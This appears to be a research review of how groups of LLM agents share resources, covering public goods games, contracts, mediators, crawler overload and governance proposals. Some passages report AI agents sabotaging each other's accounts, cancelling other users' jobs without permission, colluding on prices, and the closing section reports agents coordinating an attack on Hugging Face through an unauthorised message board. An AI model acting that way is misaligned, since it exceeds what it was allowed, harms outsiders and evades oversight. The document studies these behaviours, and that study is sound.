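Selection raised the average payoff to at least 99% of the possible gain under repetition, mediators and contracts, partly because it removed models that handled the rules badly. GPT-4o, for instance, often failed to delegate to the mediator and obtained only 24% of the possible gain, compared with 85% to 87% for Claude and the two versions of Gemini. If users don't switch models, results in deployment might stay closer to those before selection.

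A contract can also raise the group's total while leaving one of the players who signed it worse off. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point each player gets when everyone defects. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 points each player gets from full cooperation. Claude's average varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes too generous under contracts.

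### What if an agent refuses?

The agents in *CoopEval* could reject a contract or ignore a mediator, but they usually had a selfish reason to accept. A self-interested agent in a mixed group may not have one. In the four-agent game, signing raises its payoff from 10 points to 20 if its three partners would all defect without a contract. If they would contribute anyway, it earns 20 points by signing and 25 by refusing.

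Unconditional cooperators weaken a contract because they contribute whether or not the fourth agent signs. To give it a reason to sign, the three cooperators would have to stop contributing if it refused, and each would then earn 10 points instead of 15.

A mediator's designer faces the same choice. Suppose the mediator contributes for its clients if at least three agents delegate. If one agent refuses, the group's total falls from 80 to 70 instead of to 40, but that agent earns 25 points. Every agent would therefore like to be the only one that stays out, and if two stay out, the mediator contributes nothing.

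Requiring everyone's agreement also becomes impractical in large groups. If each agent independently signs with a probability of 99%, a contract among four agents takes effect 96% of the time, but one among 100 agents does so only 37% of the time. A contract could instead bind only those who sign. In the four-agent game, three signatories who contribute earn 15 points each, more than the 10 they would get without cooperation. Two signatories would earn 10 each and so gain nothing. In a group of 100, more than half would have to sign before the signatories gained anything.

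None of these experiments tested a contract or mediator by putting an agent that always refuses into an otherwise cooperative group. GPT-4o's failures to delegate come closest, but they seem to reflect poor play rather than a strategy. Willis and colleagues describe research on cooperation mechanisms for language-model agents as still at an early stage, and the largest groups in *CoopEval* had only three members.

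#### Excluding refusers

A group can make refusal unprofitable if it can exclude those who refuse from the benefit. A defector then earns less than it would by contributing, as in the earlier example where only contributors share the pot, but the direct loss remains.

The experiment by Gürerk and colleagues worked partly by exclusion, because a person or agent who avoided the group with sanctions also lost access to its pot. Nearly all the people eventually joined that group, but o1-mini mostly stayed out. Exclusion therefore protects contributors but doesn't necessarily persuade a free-rider to join them.

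*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from games between self-interested agents, in which one agent decides whether to help another. After each meeting, the recipient tells everyone how the donor behaved, and future donors can refuse to help an agent with a bad reputation. When the researchers introduced persistent defectors, the other agents gradually stopped helping them but kept cooperating among themselves.

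Zhu and colleagues also worked out that this can last only if agents value the next round at least c/b times as much as the current one, where c is what the donor gives up and b is what the recipient gains. If a gift doubles in value, for example, the next round has to count at least half as much. The game also can't have a known last round, because a self-interested agent would defect in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

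Reputation worked better here than in *CoopEval*, perhaps because agents shared judgements as well as records. Each message used one of five tones, and Zhu and colleagues found that good-or-bad labels couldn't fully replace the tones. Donors could also refuse a defector without refusing anyone else, which fishermen sharing a lake can't do unless somebody controls access to it.

#### Choosing partners

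Cooperative agents could also leave a group that contains a refuser and form another, but they would need some way to recognise reliable partners. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose between sets of rules but hid their identities, and Tewolde and colleagues assigned partners at random, so neither experiment can show whether free choice of partners would isolate a free-rider or let it move from one group to the next.

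#### Making the rules mandatory

The operator of a shared service can require agents to accept its rules before they use the service. If the operator also imposes the fines, no member has to spend its own resources on enforcement. The closest test of this arrangement in a mixed group is the experiment by Seyedin and colleagues described earlier, in which groups that included the free-riding model Qwen cooperated more when a manager could punish members.

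*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules imposed from outside with rules that agents wrote themselves. Six agents running on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B played a public goods game, each with 10 tokens per round. In some runs, the agents proposed rules and voted on them every ten rounds. In others, they received a fixed set of rules that an automated search had found to work well. These rules required each agent to contribute all 10 tokens and to spend 1 token punishing anyone who didn't.

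Each punishment removed 3 tokens. In a full group of six with a factor of 1.5, an agent gains 7.5 tokens by defecting, so the rule deters defection if at least three of the other five agents obey it. The fixed rules scored 0.47 on a measure that combines productivity, survival and free-riding, compared with 0.38 for the agents' own rules. The highest possible score was about 0.60.

The agents never proposed that members pay to punish each other in any of 30 runs across three games. They preferred minimum contributions and appeals to fairness, although one example of their rules includes a 5% penalty for contributing too little. If that penalty applied to the 10-token endowment, it would be half a token, far too little to deter a defector.

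Mandatory rules can do harm when conditions change. Niranjani and colleagues lowered the factor that multiplies contributions from 1.5 to 0.75, so every 10 tokens contributed became 7.5 and the group did best by contributing nothing. The fixed rules still required agents to contribute and to punish those who refused, even though refusing would have raised the collective payoff. The fixed rules scored 0.48 after the change, while the agents' own rules scored 0.54.

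## Group losses where no agent was made selfish

Groups of AI agents lose a great deal even when no member has been made selfish, and those losses remain when a free-rider joins. A poor result in a mixed group may therefore have little to do with its self-interested minority. Rules that remove the gain from defecting can prevent only the losses that defecting causes.

### When helping costs nothing

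In Yadav and colleagues' game, ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds, all with instructions to maximise the group's revenue. Each agent starts with some of 100 pieces of information, and a public directory lists who has what. Every agent always has two open tasks, and each task requires four pieces, most of which other agents usually hold. Helping is free, and an agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy. Each completed task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it.

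The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others request and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A task takes two rounds from request to submission, so ten agents with two tasks each can complete about 200 tasks. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204.

The o3 agents completed 34 tasks (17%), while the weaker o3-mini agents completed 103 (50%). To find out why groups fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system requested every missing piece, so any shortfall should come from agents that don't share. In the other, the system answered every request, so any shortfall should come from agents that ask for too little or fail to submit. The table gives each group's output as a percentage of the program's.

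| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The o3 agents were able to ask and submit well, since they nearly matched the program once the system supplied the replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared readily but asked poorly.

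The agents' private notes support this reading of o3. Yadav and colleagues searched the notes for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's.

The diagnosis is less convincing for o3-mini, which Yadav and colleagues also class as uncooperative. Only 0.1% of its notes contained such phrases, and without automation it truthfully answered about 95% of requests. Reluctance to share would not easily explain, on its own, why output fell by two thirds when the system took over the asking. Its agents also submitted 61% of the tasks for which they had all four pieces, down from 95%. The many automatic requests may have distracted them.

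Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies, including a bonus for sharing and clearer instructions. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece of information sent, a tenth of a task's value, raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, half of what the program achieved. Spelling out the best policy in the prompt raised it to 63. GPT-5-mini's output rose from 79 tasks to 137 with the bonus and 157 with the instructions, although the first experiment had suggested that it knew what to do and didn't share. An agent may withhold information because it gains nothing by sharing, or because it doesn't realise that cooperating means answering every request.

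The third remedy hid other agents' revenues, along with some messages and notes, because this information might encourage competition. It helped the weaker models most, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer tasks.

Group size also affected performance. With 20 agents, the program completed about 400 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 51% of that total, down from 65%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 73%, down from 79%. This is one more reason to keep group size fixed when testing a selfish newcomer.

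### One agent for each user

Yadav and colleagues gave all their agents a shared goal, but in the 77 scenarios of Paliskara and colleagues, each member of a team served a different person. The table shows how close these teams came to the best possible result when their members could message each other, and how close a single agent serving everyone came. The results are for two of Anthropic's models.

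| Shared resource | Opus 5, single agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, single agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for adding code to a release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, agents placed group food orders or booked trips, and one user had a special request, such as paying more than an even share so that others could pay less. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the team did.

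#### Agents that never acted

A group can waste a shared computing budget without anyone trying to take it for themselves. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. The jobs start automatically and, at their planned speed, would use up the budget in a little over five hours, while most need about 15 hours to finish. If every agent just lets its user's jobs run, the group will get little or nothing from the budget.

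Two of the four researchers had said that their work could wait or that partial results were fine. If their agents had cancelled those jobs at the start, the budget would have covered all 40 of the third researcher's jobs and five of the fourth researcher's ten. But this required agents to act, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

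GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Yet runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Cancelling a rival's job can raise the group's total if nothing would finish otherwise, even though it looks selfish.

Adding a team leader with no jobs of its own raised scores by 13 to 57 percentage points, even when the leader could only give advice. Better direction may explain only part of this improvement, because the users in these runs also told their agents to accept the leader's decisions. A user who wanted an advantage would be unlikely to give that instruction, so weaker loyalty to each user may also have raised scores.

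The code queue gives better evidence that the groups lacked direction. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader as with one, as long as they knew which changes the release manager considered most important. Teams with a leader reached 97% of the best possible result.

#### Agents that were too polite

At the clinic, every urgent appointment required moving a routine one. When Opus 5 agents missed an urgent patient's deadline, they had usually booked a later day instead of moving someone else's appointment. Sonnet 5 agents often offered a waiting list or self-care advice. These agents failed their own patients by not pushing hard enough for them, which is nearly the opposite of self-interest.

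Three instructions fixed most of this. Agents had to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, act on information that came through another caller, and book the appointment before ending the call. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 teams and 92% for Sonnet 5 teams, both higher than for a single agent without the instructions. Messages between agents helped little. Opus 5 teams did better without them (81% versus 70%), perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

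#### Messages that arrived too late

The special request reached the ordering agent's inbox in at least 94% of the team runs that produced a group order. But in roughly a third to half of those runs, the agent placed the order before the message entered its working context. It honoured the request in 56% to 68% of runs when it had seen the message and in 19% to 36% when it hadn't.

On a second try, 73% of the failed Opus 5 orders and 62% of the failed Sonnet 5 orders succeeded when agents had to read their messages before checkout. Without that rule, 46% and 30% succeeded, so the rule raised the success rate by about 30 percentage points.

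Agents often failed to honour the request even after seeing it, so late messages don't explain everything. In 65% to 77% of team runs, at least one agent made an edit that went against the request. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent also made a claim about somebody that it had no basis for.

### Whether loyalty counts as self-interest

An agent that serves only its own user counts as self-interested because of its effect on the group. In the public goods game, the other members lose as much from a faithful assistant that withholds its user's 10 points as from a greedy agent that withholds the same amount.

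Many developers want more of this loyalty. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* compares AI agents with lawyers and estate agents, who owe their clients care, loyalty and confidentiality. It also cites a simulated market in which agents accepted the first offer they received up to 93% of the time. A user would reasonably see that as a defect, but an agent trained to bargain harder for its user might also take more from a shared resource.

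Users don't always want the largest possible share, though. One of the researchers in the computing scenario said that Friday would be "genuinely fine" for her jobs. An agent that fought for her share that night would hurt the group without helping her. A user's interests conflict with the group's only if the user would still want the resource after learning how taking it would harm everyone else. Agents often act without asking users whether they would.

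Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict that such flexibility could not resolve. Three copies of a model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at first none knew about the other two. They soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them. Agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing work.

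All three agents were following orders, and none had been told to be hostile. But the outcome of the same conflict of loyalties varied greatly between models. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the two losers gave up their orders. That spared the group further damage, but the losers' users had not consented to it.

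### Overuse beyond what self-interest explains

The agents in *Draining the Energy Commons* were mildly self-interested. Their prompts told them to secure their own electricity supply but also warned that heavy use of a shared reserve could reduce what everyone got later. Each group had four copies of the same model, so no agent was designed to be greedier than the others. The agents couldn't communicate or see what the others took.

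Together, the four needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night from the reserve. Like GovSim's lake, the reserve regrew, and the researchers varied how fast. When it could replace at least 11 kWh a round, the groups preserved it. At the slowest setting, it could replace at most about 9.2 kWh, and 29 of 30 groups practically emptied it within 24 rounds.

Preventing this required each agent to save only about 0.46 kWh a night, less than 5% of its total night-time demand, not counting wear on the reserve. Instead, the agents met almost all their demand at first, and more than 93% of the energy they had to get from the ordinary grid came in the second half of the game.

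To test whether self-interest explained the result, the researchers calculated what four purely self-interested agents would do if each chose the best policy for itself. Their behavior depended on how much weight they gave future rounds. They preserved the reserve if each round counted 95% as much as the one before, but drained it about as far as the language models had if each counted 90% as much. This difference compounds, so a benefit ten rounds away keeps 60% of its value in the first case and 35% in the second.

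Patient selfish agents would therefore have done better than the models did. The study concludes that self-interest alone was not the cause, though its results don't show whether the agents planned poorly, misunderstood regrowth or failed to coordinate. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall in the reserve by more than three quarters but made no significant difference for GPT or Grok. Much of Gemini's loss, at least, seems to have come from poor planning.

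### Copies that fail together

Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistake at the same time. In Anthropic's experiments, agents that shared a job queue wrote programs that checked it 30 times a second, each trying to get its own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and defected at once. This conformity can also make it easy for agents to fix prices.

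This complicates the comparison between uniform and mixed groups. Replacing one copy with a selfish agent both adds a defector and makes the group less uniform. If the selfish agent runs on a different model, a researcher would need a comparison group in which a cooperative agent runs on that second model to separate the two effects.

Groups can also fail when their members have no conflict. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong choice, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%. The agents either didn't mention what they alone knew or didn't press the point once the others seemed to agree.

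### Finding the cause of a loss

A researcher could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time, starting from the best possible result.

| Step | What the drop in payoff measures | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serves everybody | Limited competence | Paliskara and colleagues |
| Several agents share the same goal | Poor coordination | Anthropic's test with scattered facts |
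| Each agent serves its own user | Divided loyalty | No close match |
| One agent becomes self-interested | The effect of the minority | Willis and colleagues |

In the computing budget task, a single Opus 5 agent reached 64% of the best possible value, so 36 points were lost without any disagreement between agents. Splitting the work among users' agents lowered the result by another 34 points, but this change combines the second and third steps. Paliskara and colleagues could have separated them by keeping the same team and telling every agent to maximise the total value.

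Suppose a researcher then made one member of that team greedy and the score fell from 30% to 20%. The group would be 80 points short of the best possible result, but the greedy agent would account for only 10 of them. Such losses aren't always additive, because a selfish member can do less damage in a group that is already failing. The researcher would therefore also want to make one member greedy in a group that works well.

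Willis and colleagues come closest to isolating that last step because they could vary the share of selfish strategies while keeping the model and group size fixed. Kulshreshtha and colleagues instructed their greedy agent to destroy the resource, and Li and Shirado replaced one model with another, which may change competence as well as self-interest.

None of these studies includes a cooperative agent that does nothing, although such agents made up most of the largest Sonnet 5 teams. In a public goods game, an idle agent contributes nothing and collects its share, so its partners can't distinguish it from a free-rider by its payoff or its choices. Clear instructions should get an idle agent to contribute, while a self-interested agent should need a change in its payoff. Yadav and colleagues tried both remedies, but only in groups of identical agents. Trying them on one unhelpful member among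 cooperative partners would show whether that member is idle or self-interested.

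## What the findings imply for deploying many agents

AI agents already share resources that they can exhaust. Online services limit how many requests they answer per minute, teams draw on one prepaid budget, and small websites have only a few servers. The best-documented case of overuse involves small websites and crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages in bulk. These crawlers were apparently collecting training data for language models.

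### Crawlers on small code-hosting sites

In January 2025, SourceHut, a small company that hosts software projects, posted a notice that aggressive crawlers were disrupting its service, and closed it two weeks later (SourceHut, 2025). A second notice ran from 17 to 24 March (SourceHut, 2025), and Willis and colleagues cite it as an example of AI systems degrading a shared resource. The status page counts the whole week as downtime, which overstates the damage, because most of the service kept working.

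*Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (DeVault, 2025) describes dozens of brief outages a week caused by web crawlers. DeVault, who founded SourceHut, spent between 20% and 100% of each week dealing with them. The crawlers ignored robots.txt, the file in which a site lists what automated visitors may fetch, and requested pages that take a lot of computing to produce. The traffic came from tens of thousands of internet addresses, each making no more than one request in any period SourceHut measured. Ryabitsev-Prime, who works on the Linux kernel project's servers, confirmed having the same problem.

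A crawler's operator keeps the data while the site and its other visitors bear most of the burden, so operators have the same incentives as users of a shared resource. But ordinary crawlers don't use a language model to decide how much to take, so we can learn little from this case about how such models behave. Because the crawlers disguised themselves, it is also unclear whether a few operators caused most of the trouble or many caused a little each.

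A newer complaint, from the company SourceHut (2026), is closer to overuse by AI agents. SourceHut reports that projects written largely with AI tend to use far more resources than others because they run wasteful automated tests, submit changes often and produce larger codebases, which their owners often abandon. Users choose what they pay, so a project's owner doesn't necessarily pay more for heavier use. However, SourceHut gives no usage figures and says its main reasons for restricting AI are political and ethical.

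### Why tests of one agent miss the problem

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) object in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. They add that aligning each agent with its own user doesn't prevent conflict when users' interests differ.

An isolated test can mislead, as the example of a busy online service shows. Suppose the service can answer 1,000 requests a minute, and refusing a request takes a tenth as much capacity as answering one. Each of its 100 users has one assistant. A restrained assistant sends 10 requests a minute and an aggressive one sends 50. Every request is equally likely to be answered.

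| Aggressive assistants | Answers each of them gets | Answers each restrained one gets | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10.0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 47.9 | 9.6 | 996 |
| 50 | 13.0 | 2.6 | 778 |
| 100 | 5.6 | – | 556 |

A developer who tests the aggressive assistant alone will see it get 50 answers a minute instead of 10. It will look nearly as good in a test among 99 restrained assistants, because each of the others loses less than half an answer. The loss becomes serious only when many assistants are aggressive. Even then, a restrained assistant gets a fifth as many answers as an aggressive one, so its user has a reason to switch.

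The Gradient Institute rejects voluntary restraint as a remedy in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report it wrote for the Australian government. It warns that an organisation whose agents respect a shared resource will soon lose out to others whose agents don't. Competition may also push users to choose agents that negotiate more forcefully. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point to early evidence in *Virtual Agent Economies* that more capable assistants get better deals for their users. They expect users to want their assistants to negotiate increasingly often.

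Measuring how often a single agent cooperates isn't enough either. Gemini's groups held up best as selfish members became more common, yet its collective strategies cooperated 39% of the time across all histories of Willis and colleagues' short public goods game, compared with 68% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's. A developer who compared only these rates might conclude that Gemini was the worst choice for a shared system.

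### Whether games predict team results

Economic games are useful for screening agents only if behaviour in them carries over to real work. The most direct test is an April 2026 study, *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. It tested 41 open-weight models in six games, usually with two groups of five agents playing five rounds. The same models then worked as teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports.

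Each project had four teams of two or three agents, each building on the work of those before it. The teams shared a budget of between $0.50 and $10. The four tasks, such as finding faults in sensor data, used artificial datasets with known answers. Another language model scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. In all, the researchers ran 17,388 simulations.

The next table shows the predicted change in each score when a model's behaviour in a game was one standard deviation higher. The estimates control for model size and results on several ability tests.

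| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort when the lowest effort sets the reward | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Larger contributions towards a threshold | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Larger withdrawals for team production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Larger harvests from a shared pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Larger harvests when members can punish | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
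| Larger contributions to the group's public good | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

All but one of these effects (the +0.043) are clearly different from zero by the study's own estimates, but they don't show that cooperative models make better teammates. Models that contributed more to the public good wrote reports that were less accurate and less complete but scored higher for quality. The quality score mainly checks for features such as statistical tests and specific numbers, so an inaccurate report can still score well.

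The two largest effects, +0.651 and −0.520, probably overstate how much each game can predict. They come from two versions of the same game, and a model that harvests heavily in one is likely to do so in the other, which makes it hard to separate their effects in a regression. A model that harvested one standard deviation more in both would have a predicted quality score only 0.13 higher.

Withdrawals for team production were the most consistent predictor, but they aren't a good measure of selfishness. In this game, agents withdraw units from a shared pool to improve their own work, and every unit withdrawn lowers the agent's own payoff. If all ten agents withdraw 6 units each, both groups succeed and each agent earns 14 points, but if they all withdraw 10, both groups still succeed and each agent earns only 10. Heavy withdrawals therefore suggest wastefulness more than selfishness. It makes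 sense that wasteful models would also finish fewer reports on a shared budget.

The statistics are also less certain than one might expect from 17,388 simulations. Each model has only one set of game results, so the comparison is based on 41 models, while the regression includes 11 measures that differ only between models. The regression has no term for other differences between models, so the stated margins of error are probably too narrow. The study claims only an association, not a causal effect.

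Prompting agents to think about what others might believe or do made them play the games more cooperatively. In the scientific work, the same kind of prompt raised completeness by only 0.023 and had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. An intervention that increases cooperation in games may therefore do little to improve a team's work.

Games are still a quick first check, since running all six took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single run of the scientific work. But every team consisted of copies of one model working towards a shared goal, so we can't tell from the results whether games predict what happens when one member serves a different user.

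### Gaps between the experiments and real deployments

Many experiments create a self-interested agent by telling it to be selfish or greedy. Real users are more likely to ask an agent to do something quickly or cheaply, and nobody has measured how often such requests lead to overuse. The share of self-interested agents in a real deployment is therefore unknown, although the predicted loss depends heavily on it.

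The agents tested also tend to be weaker than the best available models. Willis and colleagues used small models at low reasoning effort to control costs, and the largest model in the scientific-work study has 70 billion parameters. Few experiments mix current frontier models from different developers. Stronger models might settle conflicts better, as Mythos 5 did when copies of it received incompatible orders, but they might also be better at exploiting their partners.

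Most of the games studied last 20 rounds or fewer and have no more than ten players, while a shared service can run for years with thousands of users. Over that time, the agents that a tested agent interacts with will change. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a booking agent that passes a test against a handful of rivals. Six months later, it may be competing with dozens of agents for scarce reservations, and the test result may no longer apply.

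### Testing groups and setting defaults

The proposals differ in who can carry them out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems that one organisation controls, systems where several organisations accept common rules, and the open internet, where no authority governs all the agents. A company can fix the first kind alone, but much of the remedy for the other two depends on a platform operator or on agreement between organisations.

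Model developers can test mixed groups before release, as Willis and colleagues did. Because the strategies are written as code, developers can also read them and reject dangerous ones. The results support testing the full range of mixtures at several group sizes, because some losses appeared only in large groups or once selfish members were the majority.

However, these tests combine strategies from a single model, while a real service will have agents from many developers. An assistant that makes each decision afresh may also depart from a strategy it wrote in advance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that organisations test their actual agents together in a shared environment. A developer that can't do this can simulate likely partners, for instance with copies of its own agent, but the results will depend on how well it predicts the other agents' behaviour. Hammond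 and colleagues call for studies that compare such tests with real deployments.

A developer could also make cooperation the default. Willis and colleagues suggest training models to favour good outcomes for the group, or adding that aim to the standard instructions, but leave both ideas for future work. Their results offer some indirect support. They measured the distance between each model's average selfish and collective strategies, relative to the usual variation within each set. In the public goods game, it was 2.0 for Claude, 1.8 for GPT and only 0.9 for Gemini. Gemini's own tendencies seem to have outweighed the instruction more often, which kept its selfish groups productive.

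A default like this helps most when users don't think about the issue. It does little against users who want an advantage, and it could frustrate a user with a good reason to insist, such as a patient who needs an urgent appointment.

### Identifying, limiting and excluding agents

A service's operator can limit how much an agent takes without knowing whether the agent is selfish. In the example with 100 assistants, a limit of 10 requests a minute per user removes the advantage of sending 50, as long as the service can turn away the extra requests using few resources. Borah's experiment with a "boss" and a "king" also supports such limits.

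But the limit works only if the operator can recognise users. Someone with five accounts could still send 50 requests. In SourceHut's case, a limit per internet address would have achieved little, because each address made at most one request. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a similar problem. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, security researchers linked its more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 90 each.

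Tomašev and colleagues propose verifiable credentials, digital documents that let others check claims about an agent. If each credential could be traced to a responsible person or company, an operator could apply one limit to all of that owner's agents and keep a record of their conduct. The technical standards exist, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that no widely trusted body issues credentials for agents. Credentials are also hard to cancel quickly once many services have accepted them. Experiments with reputation systems have had mixed results, so a record of past conduct may not be enough to make other agents cooperate.

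Another option is to make each request require some computation. In March 2025, SourceHut began to require browsers to solve a small computing puzzle before they could load its pages. The puzzle takes little computation for someone who opens a few pages, but the work adds up for a crawler that requests millions. Users who logged in could skip the puzzle, which gave them a reason to identify themselves. SourceHut considered the problem solved at the time, but by August 2026 it was again reporting outages from crawlers. SourceHut doesn't say whether the crawlers were solving the puzzle or overloading the site in another way.

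Auctions are a more flexible way to set a price. Tomašev and colleagues describe two assistants that want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way in return for a payment in a virtual currency, which it can later spend on something its user cares about more. This could direct scarce places to the people who value them most, but people with more money or better negotiating agents could win most of the auctions. Tomašev and colleagues warn that such markets could widen inequality.

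If limits and prices fail, an operator can slow or pause all use of the shared resource once the total gets too high. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends doing this in stages and keeping the exact trigger secret, so that agents can't stay just below it. The measure protects the resource but also slows agents that were already using it sparingly. Tomašev and colleagues argue that such safeguards must be in place beforehand, because agents act too fast for people to step in.

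Excluding repeat overusers can hurt innocent users. SourceHut blocked several cloud providers, including Google and Microsoft, because so much crawler traffic came from their networks. Legitimate customers of those providers then had to email SourceHut to ask for an exception. Better identification of crawlers would let an operator block one company's crawler instead of an entire network.

SourceHut's August 2026 rules go further and ban most AI-assisted work from new projects, whether or not a project overuses the service. The company relies on users' honesty rather than automated detection, but it will suspend people who mislead it. This approach may work in a small community, where users care about their standing, but it is unlikely to stop anonymous crawlers. It is too early to tell whether the rules reduce the load.

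### Whose payoff counts

All these proposals assume that a higher collective payoff is good, but the payoff in a game includes only the players. If several crawlers agreed to take turns on a small website, they might all collect more data but slow the site for human visitors. A designer who measured only the crawlers' results would consider the arrangement a success and miss the harm to visitors.

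The conflict is clearest when the agents are sellers. Suppose four agents sell the same product, which costs them $10 per unit to supply. A hundred customers each want one and would pay up to $20. The agents can agree on a price of $16 and share the sales equally, or one can undercut the others.

| Prices | The four sellers earn | Customers save in total |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $16 | $600 | $400 |
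| One charges $15 and gets all the sales | $500 | $500 |
| All charge $10 | $0 | $1,000 |

The defector undercuts the other sellers, which raises its own profit from $150 to $500 and lowers the group's total from $600 to $500. If the others respond with a price war, the group loses all its profit. The sellers suffer both the direct and follow-on losses of a social dilemma, but customers gain every dollar the sellers lose. If the high price had also kept some customers from buying, the defector would have made people better off overall.

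Anthropic tested a market of this kind with three to eight agents, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they began to collude almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still colluded by matching each other's prices to the cent on a public listings board. Banning messages between sellers would therefore not have been enough to protect customers.

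Earlier models showed the same result. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found that pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that seemingly harmless changes in their instructions affected how far prices rose. Pricing software that doesn't use language models can also have this effect in real markets. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites evidence from German petrol stations, whose profit margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors after they adopted pricing algorithms.

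Measures that help agents cooperate can also help them collude. For example, sellers could use a reputation system to identify those that cut prices, and sanctions to punish them. A default instruction to maximise the group's payoff would be harmful if the group consisted only of sellers. Developers would need to define the group to include customers and anyone else the agents affect.

Companies profit when their agents collude, so they have little reason to look for collusion themselves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends that the marketplace monitor sellers for matching price changes. It also suggests checking agents' messages and written reasoning, but warns against training agents to avoid whatever the monitor looks for, because they may learn to collude in ways that are harder to detect.

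Cooperation between agents can harm outsiders in other ways. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the research organisation METR, describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meant the agents to work independently, but about 1,200 organised themselves and about 700 joined the attack. They divided up the work, and some sacrificed themselves for the group. An agent that refused to help would have been a defector by the group's standards, but its refusal would have made the attack harder.
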